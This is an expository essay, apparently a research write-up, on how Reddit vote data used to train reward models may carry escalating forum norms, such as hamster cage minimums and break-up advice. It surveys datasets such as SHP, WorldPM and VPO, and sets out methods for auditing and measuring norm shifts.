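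A few popular threads can also supply a large share of the labels. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for similar ones. They took up to 50 comments per post, which allows at most 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs from one thread, though the other conditions remove many of them. Stanford suggests limiting the number of pairs per post during training, and perhaps keeping only those in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. Requiring that gap makes the labels easier to predict, but it also favors questions on which the forum looks most united, which is a drawback for someone worried about a one-sided norm.

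### Fifteen million pairs

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used forum votes on a much larger scale. For each question, they randomly picked two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. As they describe it, the rule doesn't require the preferred answer to be the later one, so some answers may have won only because they were posted first.

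To choose a source, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the StackExchange model scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. On a test of ordinary users' choices between chatbot answers, the Reddit model scored 55.1%, not far above guessing. They therefore used only StackExchange for the main training runs, with about 15 million pairs and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

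More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones did. Results on subjective tests, where people or other AI models chose the answer they preferred, showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their models becoming more neutral about style with scale, while some of the judges behind the tests favoured longer or more elaborate answers.

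Whether an 85 cm cage is acceptable is partly a factual question, but where the evidence is thin, it resembles the subjective tests more than the mathematical ones. These results don't support the hope that a forum's peculiar norms will average out with enough votes. They also aren't evidence of contamination, since none of the tests measures how demanding an answer is.

It is mildly reassuring that a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted users' choices as well as one trained on the whole network (62.9% against 62.8%). A mathematics board has no norms about cages, so much of what a reward model learns from votes must be general, such as preferring relevant and correct answers. But Stanford warns that a model trained on r/AskCulinary votes will predict r/AskCarGuys votes poorly. Both could be true if benchmarks mostly test qualities that every forum rewards, while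 predicting a particular forum's votes also depends on its local tastes. A good benchmark score would then be weak evidence that a reward model is free of those tastes.

Alibaba's Qwen team, which led the work, also used the model in its own training process and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests, so at least one major developer has tried forum votes in its pipeline.

### Counting the votes as well as the winner

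An ordinary label treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, proposed using the vote counts to set a softer target. If two answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the target probability that the first is better is

p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The formula treats each vote as an independent choice between the two answers. It starts from a prior that favours neither answer, updates it with the votes, and uses the mean of the result as the target. The positive constant c sets the strength of the prior, which keeps a handful of votes from producing an extreme target.

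Their example comes from a baking thread in SHP. Someone who had halved the sugar in a cheesecake asked whether other people did the same. The top comment, with 101 votes, explained that the sugar balances the richness of the other ingredients. The comments with 15, 14 and 9 votes came from people who cut the sugar themselves. With c = 1, three of the possible pairs give these targets, and the Bradley–Terry model turns each target into a score gap of ln((v₁ + c) / (v₂ + c)):

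| Votes | Ordinary target | VPO target | Score gap under VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 14 to 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 to 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

VPO never sets a more certain target than an ordinary label does, so it strengthens a lopsided vote only relative to close ones, but this can still change the outcome. Suppose a strict answer beats a lenient one by 101 votes to 9 in each of five pairs, and a lenient answer beats a strict one by 15 to 14 in each of five others. Ordinary labels record five wins each, so the gap between strict and lenient is zero. Under VPO, the average target for the strict answer is about 0.70, which gives a gap of 0.83 in its favour.

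This would be reasonable if 110 people had each considered both answers and voted independently. But Reddit displays its scores, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts further upvotes. Suppose independent voters would have favoured a strict reply by 12 to 9, but others followed the crowd and raised the strict reply's score to 101. The target would rise from 0.57 to 0.91. Readers can also upvote both comments or see only one of them, and the formula doesn't account for either case.

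VPO should help where a forum is divided. A strict reply that wins by 15 to 14 counts as a full win under ordinary labels but nearly a tie under VPO. Cho and colleagues also report better answers overall. On SHP questions, an AI judge compared trained LLaMA 7B models with the model they started from. It preferred the one trained with ordinary DPO 42.1% of the time and the one trained with the vote-based version 51.8% of the time. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the rate rose only from 52.9% to 53.4%. These comparisons measured general quality, so the effect on strictness is an inference from the formula.

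### Verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole

The explicit verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole attracted researchers who wanted moral judgments. Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi published Scruples in 2020, with about 625,000 verdicts on 32,000 real-life stories. They kept the split among commenters on each story, such as 60 to 40.

For Social Chemistry 101, also from 2020, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues collected situations from the subreddit and several other sources, including an advice column. Paid crowdworkers then wrote roughly 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations. Because the workers supplied the norms, an escalated standard on the subreddit would reach this dataset mainly through the choice of situations. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI used both datasets to help train Delphi, a system that answered moral questions.

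Some later researchers have gone back to the subreddit itself. Goglia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used it to study majority influence, and Myra Cheng and colleagues used its verdicts in ELEPHANT (2025), a test of whether chatbots side with their users too readily. Such a test treats the subreddit's verdicts as correct. If the subreddit is harsher than most people, a model that agrees with most people will look too lenient. A developer who then trains the model to do better on the test will make it harsher, even if the training data contains no forum posts.

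### What a vote total hides

SHP records the percentage of upvotes for each post but only the net score for each comment, so a contested comment can look the same as a popular one. A score of 100 can come from 99 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 1,099 upvotes and 1,000 downvotes.

The total also doesn't show who voted. Stanford has no demographic data on individual subreddits but notes that Reddit users overall are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Newcomers, who are more likely to hold the outside standard, may have slightly less influence. Goyal and colleagues found that newcomers' posts had about 6% lower odds of a high score, although they studied posts, not the comments that SHP uses.

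Members who have left a forum don't vote. If a forum has 600 members who favour a strict reply and 400 who favour a lenient one, and each votes for the reply they agree with, the strict reply gets 60% of the votes, a log-odds gap of 0.41. If half the lenient members leave, it gets 75%, and the gap rises to 1.10. A reward model trained on the later votes would learn a much stronger preference for the strict reply.

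A comment's vote total doesn't show why people voted for it. The preferred comment in SHP isn't necessarily the more accurate one, and most comments cite no sources. The cheesecake comment may have won because it explained the chemistry, defended the recipe or was well written. A model trained on that preference could learn to explain its reasons, which would improve it, or to discourage people from changing recipes, a norm that three of the four commenters in the example don't follow.

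### Working out what the labels reward

Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding which qualities of an answer go with winning, without deciding in advance what to look for. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a numerical description of how they differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active in a typical pair. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to match a recognisable contrast, such as joking against serious advice. A positive value means that answer A has more of the quality, and a negative value means that B has.
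3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in words. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to winning.

The regression is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the effect of interest. The term for length matters because people often prefer longer answers, and a feature that merely accompanied length would otherwise seem important. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. It is an association and may not be a cause, but a reward model can learn from either.

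The first three steps identify ways the paired answers differ that voters could have expressed a view on. The researchers call these measurable preferences, and the steps find them without using the labels. The regression then identifies the expressed preferences.

For Reddit, they used pairs from SHP-2 in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and twice as many as the loser, with at most 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. Some of the features bear on advice about care:

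| Quality of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 | 18% |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| No measurements, exact data or links | +7 | 10% |
| A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |
| Cautionary and corrective advice | 0 | 11% |
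| Cautious alternatives or workarounds | −4 | 10% |

On these figures, "go as big as you can, she'll love it" has several advantages over a careful reply with the German veterinary association's dimensions and a link. The feature descriptions are rough, though. One feature for long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes adds 29 points, while another for detailed explanations subtracts 10.

None of the features measures strictness. Cautionary and corrective advice is perhaps the closest, and it made no difference to the win rate. In a separate comparison, a language model marked which answer in each pair was more critical and put more emphasis on harms. Reddit users tended to prefer the more critical answer, whereas the annotators behind another dataset, Community Alignment, tended to reject it. But an answer can be critical without being strict, or the reverse. "That cage is a waste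 of money" makes no demand, while "you're doing great, now get her a bigger one" makes one without criticizing.

Strictness could still be affecting the votes. The rarest feature in the Reddit results appears in 7% of pairs, and only three of the 70 subreddits in the data, about 4%, are about animal care. A contrast that mattered only in those three would probably be too rare to get one of the 32 features. The features also predict Reddit's labels less well than a reward model does, scoring 0.717 against 0.833 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They account for about 65% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, and a preference for strictness could be in the rest.

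Preferences also vary between datasets. In PRISM, where people discussed contentious subjects with chatbots, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points, the reverse of the Reddit result. Answers that gave emotional support in place of actionable advice gained 7 points, the same direction as on Reddit. The topics may explain some of the difference, since people may judge an unqualified answer about abortion differently from one about baking powder. If a developer mixes the two datasets, the preferences could cancel out or combine in ways that are hard to predict.

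The method can also locate labels that need correcting. On LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and voters often chose toxic content over a refusal. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. A fairly small number of labels can account for much of a reward model's bad behaviour. But swapping labels requires someone to know which answer is right. That is often clear for a toxic request, but for a question about an 85 cm cage, swapping might only replace the forum's standard with the auditor's.

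### Adding strictness to the list

An auditor who suspects that the labels reward strictness has to test for it directly. The easiest way is probably to adapt the comparison across datasets. The auditor defines what counts as stricter for the topic, has a language model mark the stricter answer in each pair, and adds the result to the regression along with length. The regression should also include definitiveness and critical tone, since strict answers may win because they sound certain.

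*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) offers another way to test such a suspicion. In constitutional AI, a model gives feedback according to written principles. The inverse method starts with existing preference labels and searches for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. The language model proposes principles that might explain individual pairs, and the algorithm then groups and ranks those principles. An auditor could add a principle such as "prefer the answer that demands a higher standard of care" and see whether it helps the model reproduce a forum's votes.

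Movva and colleagues compared the top ten results from each method on five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. On Reddit, all ten features did, compared with four principles. The principles also did not capture LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. However, Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, and on one safety dataset the principles did better when both sets were in the same regression.

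Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a preference model in words. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as tradition or privacy for moral dilemmas. The preference model then learns only in terms of those dimensions. Strictness could be one of them even if it rarely affected the votes, because the dimensions come from possible reasons, not from patterns in the labels. It could also be missed, since 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between options for chatbot answers.

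In two experiments with about 450 people each, the named dimensions predicted choices better than an equal number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. For dilemmas, this added another 4.5 points when they could only accept or remove an inference, and 2.3 when they could adjust it. For films, accepting or removing inferences didn't improve accuracy, yet participants still preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. An auditor could likewise be convinced by a plausible account of a forum's values that doesn't predict its votes, so the account needs testing on pairs that weren't used to produce it.

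These corrections also depended on being able to ask the person who made the choice. Nobody can ask the people who upvoted the cheesecake comment whether they cared about the recipe or just liked the explanation. An auditor could ask the forum's current members instead, but that would miss everyone who has left since the vote.

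## Measuring whether a standard has risen

Suppose an auditor has fifteen years of posts from a hamster forum and wants to know whether its members now demand larger cages. The auditor needs to compare answers to the same question, in threads of similar size, and to know which members wrote them. Averaging all the posts would give a poor answer, because the questions, the number of replies and the membership may all have changed along with people's opinions.

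### From an archive to a trend

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose a question that beginners ask every year, such as whether a cage of a stated size is big enough for one hamster.
2. Record the standard that each answer states.
3. Place each answer on a strictness scale, which orders answers from lenient to demanding.
4. Give each kind of question the same weight in every year.
5. Plot two lines, one for the average answer and one for the answer with the most votes.

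Some answers name a minimum size, which makes the second step easy. Others just give a verdict, such as "85 cm is too small", which shows only that the author's minimum is above 85 cm. Answers that state no standard need counting too, because people who doubt a norm may stop giving verdicts before they start arguing against it.

The strictness scale for verdicts might run from "fine as it is" through "upgrade when you can" to "give the animal to someone else". Coders should read the answers in random order with the dates removed. Otherwise their own thresholds could drift as they read from one year's answers to the next, much as Levari's participants started calling purple dots blue.

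The fourth step matters because beginners' cages change. In this invented example, replies become harsher about both small and large cages, but fewer beginners have small ones:

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies calling a small cage inadequate | 90% | 95% |
| Replies calling a large cage inadequate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of questions about small cages | 50% | 20% |
| All replies calling the cage inadequate | 60% | 51% |
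| The same, with half the weight on each cage size | 60% | 67.5% |

The raw figure falls by 9 points although the forum became stricter about every cage. With equal weights, it rises by 7.5.

The auditor can track both the average answer, which shows what members say, and the most-approved answer, which shows what they reward. The most-approved answer probably matters more for training data, since developers tend to select or label answers by their votes. But it can become stricter just because a forum has grown. Suppose that one reply in ten calls the cage cruel, and that voters put such a reply at the top whenever there is one. It would top 27% of threads with three replies and 47% of threads with six, even though neither the repliers nor the voters had changed. The auditor should therefore compare threads with similar numbers of replies.

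Small samples can also make chance variation look like a rising standard. With 50 independent answers a year, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such years is about 10 points, so a rise from 50% to 60% could easily be chance. Replies in one thread also influence each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

Reagle (2025), in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, warns that the public collections of Reddit data are incomplete and that people gathered parts of them with different tools. A forum's written rules would be a useful check on the trend, but Reddit does not date its rules pages, so Reagle had to look for old versions in the Internet Archive, whose coverage is sparse.

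### Approval plotted against behaviour

A trend line shows where the standard is but not how much members care about it or how much they agree on it. The social psychologist Jay Jackson's 1966 return potential model measures both. It plots behaviour on the horizontal axis and members' approval of each behaviour on the vertical axis.

Suppose a hamster forum's approval is −5 for a 60 cm cage, −1 for 80 cm, +4 for 100 cm, +6 for 120 cm and +5 for 150 cm. Approval peaks at 120 cm, which is called the point of maximum return. This peak is the forum's ideal, but a norm is a standard of acceptable conduct. The point where approval turns positive, about 84 cm by linear interpolation, is a better estimate of the minimum the forum accepts. A forum could raise its ideal for years without becoming less tolerant of ordinary cages, so an auditor should track both points.

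Jackson's model also measures norm intensity, which is how strongly the group approves or disapproves of a given behaviour, and crystallization, which is how much its members agree about that behaviour.

Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, applied the model to comments that people posted between 2019 and 2023 on 13 subreddits:

| Topic | Subreddits |
|---|---|
| Gender | askmen, askwomen, asktransgender |
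| Politics | democrats, republican, libertarian |
| Science | askscience, asksciencediscussion, shittyaskscience (a parody) |
| Finance | stocks, pennystocks, wallstreetbets, wallstreetbetsnew |

They measured politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. Verbosity was a character count. For each of the other qualities, GPT-4 judged which of two comments had more of it, and they trained a small classifier on those judgments. A comment's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

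Plotting real votes against this scale would mix the effect of a quality such as formality with the effects of everything else about a comment. To avoid this, Park and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each comment at five levels of one quality while trying to keep its meaning. Another model, trained on the subreddit's votes, predicted the score of each version. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, so they attribute the 3 extra points to formality. Many such comparisons produce the curve.

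For n comments at one place on the scale, with predicted approval ψ₁ to ψₙ, the two further measures are

norm intensity: NI = (ψ₁ + … + ψₙ) / n

crystallization: CR = n / [(ψ₁ − NI)² + … + (ψₙ − NI)²].

Crystallization is one divided by the variance of the predicted scores. Predicted scores of 4, 5 and 6 have an intensity of 5 and a crystallization of 1.5. Scores of 0, 5 and 10 have the same intensity but a crystallization of only 0.06. Crystallization is an imperfect measure of agreement because it captures how much scores vary between comments but misses disagreement over a single comment, which net scores hide.

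The validation results are decent for qualities this hard to define. Three people compared the same pairs of comments, and their agreement averaged 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 74.2 to 83.0 out of 100 against the majority's choices, depending on the topic. Human reviewers judged that 86% of the rewrites kept roughly the original meaning and that 71% could plausibly appear on the subreddit, compared with 91% of the original comments.

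The model of votes picked the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given only the comment's text, it was right about 62% of the time. Much of its accuracy therefore came from the post's title and the comment's timing, and the signal from the comment's content was fairly weak.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Park and colleagues report that r/askscience most favours serious comments, in line with its ban on jokes, but in an appendix they describe it as liking humorous comments more than the other two science subreddits do.

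Between 2019–2020 and 2021–2023, norms shifted more for behaviours that had high intensity and low crystallization in the first period. Together, the two measures explained from 9% (verbosity) to 28% (humour) of the variation in later shifts. Crystallization added little except for politeness and supportiveness.

Park and colleagues calculated each shift as the earlier intensity minus the later one, so the positive link with intensity means that highly approved behaviours tended to lose approval. An auditor shouldn't read it as a forecast of rising standards. Random error alone would produce some of this decline, because an unusually high first measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The test also concerns approval at fixed points on the scale and doesn't show whether the peak of the curve moved.

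All six qualities concern style, and someone can tell a beginner very politely that an 85 cm cage is cruel. Measuring strictness would therefore be a new use of the method and would need at least one change. Park and colleagues discard rewrites that stray too far from the original meaning. Changing "85 cm is fine" to "85 cm is too small" reverses the meaning, so their filter might discard the rewrites an auditor needs. It would be safer to change only the number in a sentence such as "she needs at least 80 cm", and to check against real votes that the number affects the model's predictions. The auditor would also have to train a separate model of votes for each period, since a single model would blend the old standard with the new.

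### Changed minds and changed members

A forum's average standard can rise when lenient members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If ten members have standards of 1 through 10, the mean is 5.5. If the two most lenient leave, the mean of the remaining eight is 6.5.

More generally, let ℓ be the share of the original members who leave and j the share of the later members who are new. Let S₁ and S₂ be the average standard of the stayers before and after, L that of the leavers and J that of the joiners. Then

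change in the mean = (S₂ − S₁) + ℓ(S₁ − L) + j(J − S₂).

The first term is the change among people who stayed, the second is the effect of departures, and the third is the effect of arrivals. In the example, the stayers don't change and no one joins, so the first and third terms are zero and departures contribute 0.2 × (6.5 − 1.5) = 1. Now suppose the eight stayers also become stricter by 0.5 each, and two newcomers arrive with a standard of 4. The stayers contribute 0.5, the departures still contribute 1, and the arrivals contribute 0.2 × (4 − 7) = −0.6. The mean rises by 0.9, to 6.4, but people changing what they say contribute only 0.5.

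Each member should count once in these averages, however much they post. If the auditor averages posts instead, the stayers will seem to have changed their minds when a strict member simply starts posting twice as often. The post-weighted average is still worth calculating, because a training file is made up of posts. Reddit users often keep several accounts and delete old ones, so someone who returns under a new name will count as both a leaver and a joiner. Since Reddit doesn't reveal who voted, the decomposition works for the average answer but not for the most-approved one.

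Research on language suggests that people are most likely to change early in their time in a community. In 2013 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues followed members of two beer-review communities. According to the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), members at first adapted to the community's language and later stopped, at a point that depended on how long they would stay. A blog post about the study, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, reports that they typically stopped adapting about a third of the way through their stay, whether it lasted one year or ten.

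If standards spread the way vocabulary does, long-standing members would keep the minimum cage size they learned early on, and the forum would grow stricter mainly as newer members replaced them. An auditor can check this by plotting the minimum cage size that members recommend over time, with a separate line for each joining year. Flat lines that start higher for each new group would point to replacement, while lines that all rise together would mean that both long-standing and newer members were raising their standards.

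The beer result may not hold for people who belong to many communities. *All Who Wander* (2015) found that such users did not drift away from a community's language over time, and kept moving closer to it when the comparison included frequent content words. People who were about to leave imitated the community better than those who stayed. People can imitate a forum's vocabulary without accepting its standards, but the finding is a reason not to assume that those who leave never fitted in.

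Even the stayers' term measures only what people say in one place. Park and colleagues followed about 2,160 people who posted on both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks, and found that the same people were more polite, supportive and formal on r/stocks. A hamster owner might likewise demand a 100 cm cage on a strict forum and accept an 80 cm one elsewhere. A rise among stayers could therefore reflect a change in what they feel able to post.

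The finance subreddits also show how a split can affect both communities. In 2021, members who disliked the culture of r/wallstreetbets set up r/wallstreetbetsnew. Approval of supportive comments then rose on the new subreddit and fell on the old one, while approval of humour moved in the opposite direction on each. This pattern would result if the people who left were those who valued support, but Park and colleagues did not separate members who left from those who stayed and adapted.

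### Break-up advice on Reddit

George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, made the best-known attempt to track a forum's standard over many years. He studied r/relationship_advice, where strangers advise people who are having trouble with a partner. When commenters become readier to recommend leaving, they are applying a stricter standard for how a partner may behave. Shao used AI to select the most upvoted comments since 2010 and sort them by type of advice. Pirate Wires' *Is Technology Destroying Marriage?* (2025), which is based partly on an interview with Shao, reports that about half now advise ending the relationship. Advice to set boundaries or go to therapy also became more common, while advice to communicate, compromise or give each other space became less common. The advice columnist Levkoff, in *Love, Unpacked with Logan*, puts the sample at 1.1 million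 comments.

Most of the earlier figures in circulation are readings from Shao's chart. In Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian publication, Samuel James reads it as follows:

| Comparison | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "End the relationship" against "communicate" | 10% more likely | about 3 times as likely |
| "End the relationship" against "compromise" | about 4 times as likely | not given |

James adds that the rise has been especially steep since 2020. The first figure is ambiguous. If it means a gap of ten percentage points, the early ratio was higher than 1.1 to 1 and the increase was smaller than it looks. If Shao's method gave each comment a single label, the decline in advice to communicate partly follows from the rise in advice to break up.

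How Shao selected comments also matters. MEL Magazine once put the forum at roughly 1,500 posts a day, or about 550,000 a year. At that rate, two years of posts would supply 1.1 million top comments, so the sample probably leaves out many threads. If comments needed a minimum number of votes to be included, the sample would favour popular threads, which are likely to be the dramatic ones.

One rival explanation is that people now post about worse relationships. The forum grew from 2.6 million subscribers when MEL Magazine wrote about it to 11.9 million members by the time of Reagle's history, and a larger audience may attract different stories. Comparing the advice given for the same type of problem would help test this, but the posts are difficult to sort by type. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), which compares the forum's advice with chatbots', used four AI models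 to sort 11,565 recent posts into 70 categories. All four chose the same category for only 17.8% of the posts. One post came from a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted on seeing his family every weekend. One model put it under boundary violations, and the others chose categories such as family conflict.

A better method would be to have one group of people rate how serious each situation is, with old and new posts mixed together and the dates and replies removed. The auditor could then check whether the forum now gives harsher advice about equally serious situations. The raters' own standards would matter little, since they would apply the same ones to posts from every year.

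Some posts are also made up. Users complain that people write outrageous stories, increasingly with AI, to attract attention, and commenters can easily reach a verdict when a story has an obvious villain. AI-written posts can't explain the whole trend, because chatbots became widely available only in late 2022, and by James's account the rise began long before that. But people could also make up stories without AI. An auditor could end the series in 2021 and then repeat the analysis on mundane posts that drew little attention, which people would have little reason to fake. Some replies may be fake too. Pirate Wires says a chatbot almost certainly wrote one top comment with 14,000 upvotes, and Levkoff suspects that bots had some effect on the figures.

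Another possibility is that the AI misread the comments. If it recognises a share s of real break-up advice and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, a true share p appears as

observed share = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Constant errors shrink a real trend and cannot create one. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true rise from 30% to 50% appears as a rise from 34% to 50%. Errors that change over time are more dangerous because they can create a false trend. Suppose the true share is always 45% and f is always 0.05, but the AI catches only 60% of break-up advice in the slang of 2010 and 95% of it in today's. The observed share would rise from about 30% to about 46%. To rule this out, people would need to label a few hundred comments from each period and compare their labels with the AI's.

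Advice may be easier to classify than situations. Van Nuenen had two people compare 50 pairs of replies, each with one from a chatbot and one from the forum. In 20 pairs, both people saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, and they always agreed on which reply favoured it more. But chatbots and Reddit users write very differently, so telling a 2012 comment from a 2022 one could be harder.

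The result can also depend on the measure. Van Nuenen counted phrases about leaving and found only 153 posts, or 1.3%, where at least 70% of the eligible comments contained such language. Shao's figure of about half is compatible with this because it describes the most upvoted comments. Van Nuenen's main comparison also used only comments of at least 200 characters. A minimum like that would exclude "Dump him and call the cops", a top comment that Pirate Wires quotes, and might exclude many of the forum's bluntest verdicts.

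Growth and turnover could still explain the change. Van Nuenen's collection has about 17 comments per post, and if early threads had far fewer, the top comment now competes with more blunt replies. Some moderators also left early on. One told other users that they had taken over r/relationships, an abandoned subreddit, to run a gentler version. If like-minded members followed, the original forum would have become harsher without them.

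The top comments probably did shift towards advising break-ups, since the reported change is large and misreading alone could produce it only if it were both severe and uneven. It is unclear how much of the shift reflects a stricter standard, because the analysis didn't control for the seriousness of the cases or the size of the threads. It also didn't test the hopeful explanation, which Levkoff considers and rejects, that people have become better at recognising bad relationships.

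### Asking outsiders the same question

An upward trend shows that a forum's standards have changed, but not how far they now are from everyone else's. Van Nuenen thinks the forum's advice is probably more extreme than what people would hear from friends, family or strangers offline. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a survey.

The survey should put a real question from the forum, in its original wording, to a sample of the target population. If the beginner who asked it wrote that the cage was 85 cm long and that nothing larger would fit in the room, respondents need both facts. A summary such as "a hamster in a small cage" is risky because it already judges the cage's size. Respondents should answer on the same strictness scale that the coders used for the forum's answers. The question must also specify whether it concerns the minimum or the ideal. Forum members who write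 "go as big as you can" may be describing an ideal. If so, comparing their answers with other people's minimum would create a false gap.

Forum members should answer the same survey anonymously. Suppose the average minimum is 110 cm in the forum's posts, 95 cm in its members' private answers and 80 cm among other owners. The 15 cm between members' private answers and other owners' answers is a real difference of opinion. The other 15 cm appears only in the posts, and could come from members overstating their views or from lenient members not posting. A survey that reaches mostly active members will miss some of the quiet ones and underestimate this second part.

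This can be done on a modest scale. Chen and colleagues had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, but a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about 5 percentage points. Deciding whom to ask is harder. Hamster owners, people considering getting a hamster and the general public may give different answers, and the right choice depends on who will use the model.

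A single survey can't show whether the forum moved away from outsiders or was always stricter, because it doesn't measure what outsiders thought in 2010. Repeating the survey every year would track any later change in the gap between them. If the forum's minimum rose from 80 to 100 cm while other owners' minimum rose from 70 to 90 cm, the gap would still be 10 cm, and the forum's own social dynamics would be a poor explanation for the rise.

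## Telling escalation from better knowledge

If a hamster forum's minimum rises while other owners' minimum stays put, the members may have been outdoing one another, or they may have read the research before anyone else. A trend line looks the same in both cases. An auditor has to look at what happened around the rise, using questions whose answers could favour the community as well as count against it:

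| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rise follow new evidence? | Members discuss a finding, then the standard moves about as far as the finding supports | The standard moves first, or moves much further |
| Do independent experts agree? | People outside the community reach a similar standard on their own | Experts disagree, or took their figure from the community |
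| What happens to dissenters? | They get reasons, and sometimes change the advice | They get insults, or moderators remove them |
| Do members count the costs? | Advice allows for money, space and time | Only the benefits come up |
| Does the standard settle? | It stops once further increases would bring little benefit | Each new standard becomes the floor for the next |

No single answer is decisive. People can be rude in defence of something true, and a standard can stop rising just because larger cages don't fit in people's homes. Even a standard that rose out of rivalry can turn out to be correct.

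### Where the hamster figures came from

The earliest firmly dated figure for pet hamsters comes from a two-page leaflet by the Tierärztliche Vereinigung für Tierschutz (2001), a German veterinary association for animal welfare. The association set a minimum of 60 × 50 cm but called 100 × 50 cm better, because hamsters want to move around a great deal when they are active. The leaflet cites no experiment.

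The minimums in square inches may have been based on the sizes of containers people could buy. *Hamster cage size*, a hobbyist's page from The Ethical Hamster Care Guide, attributes the 450-square-inch minimum to a 2015 decision on a forum called The Hamster Hideout, which used the floor area of the largest Ikea Samla storage bin. According to the page, the previous minimum of 360 square inches was the floor area of an American 20-gallon tank.

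People usually attribute the 80 × 50 cm minimum enclosure size for hamsters to the RSPCA, Britain's largest animal welfare charity. Three posters in the 2018 thread *Cage Minimums* remembered the RSPCA as the source, as did the campaigners behind the petition *Bring back the 80x50cm RSPCA minimum enclosure size for Hamsters*.

| Date | Standard | Floor area | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
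| June 2001 | 60 × 50 cm minimum, 100 × 50 cm "better" | 3,000 and 5,000 cm² | The German association's leaflet |
| Before 2015 | 360 square inches | 2,300 cm² | A hobbyist's account only |
| 2015 | 450 square inches | 2,900 cm² | A hobbyist's account only |
| Before April 2018 | 80 × 50 cm | 4,000 cm² | Hobbyists' and campaigners' recollections of RSPCA advice |
| By 2022 | 100 × 50 cm as a minimum | 5,000 cm² | A German study citing the association |
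| By December 2024 | 100 × 50 cm as a minimum | 5,000 cm² | PDSA's advice page |
| Undated | 1,000 square inches, or 1,550 for Syrian hamsters | 6,500 and 10,000 cm² | One hobbyist's personal recommendation |

These dates suggest that hobbyists didn't simply follow the science. The main experiment on cage size came out in 2007, and by the guide's account, hobbyists settled on the size of a storage bin eight years later. The German figure of 100 × 50 cm was in print six years before the experiment, and afterwards it went from being "better" to being the minimum. In *Hamster-Basics kurzgefasst*, a German veterinary article, Glöckner (2018) attributes the change in advice to steadily growing knowledge about hamsters. That suggests learning, even though the number itself didn't come from the experiment.

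A forum's archive could show whether members discussed the experiment before they began to demand larger cages. If they did, they were probably learning from it, though rather late. If they started to cite it only afterwards, it looks more like a justification for something they already wanted.

### What the experiments support

For *Behaviour of golden hamsters (Mesocricetus auratus) kept in four different cage sizes* (2007), Fischer, Gebhardt-Henrich and Steiger filmed 60 female golden (Syrian) hamsters, each living alone in a cage with a floor of 1,800, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 cm². All the cages had the same depth of litter, the same enrichment and a 30 cm running wheel. The main sign of poor welfare was repetitive gnawing on the cage wire.

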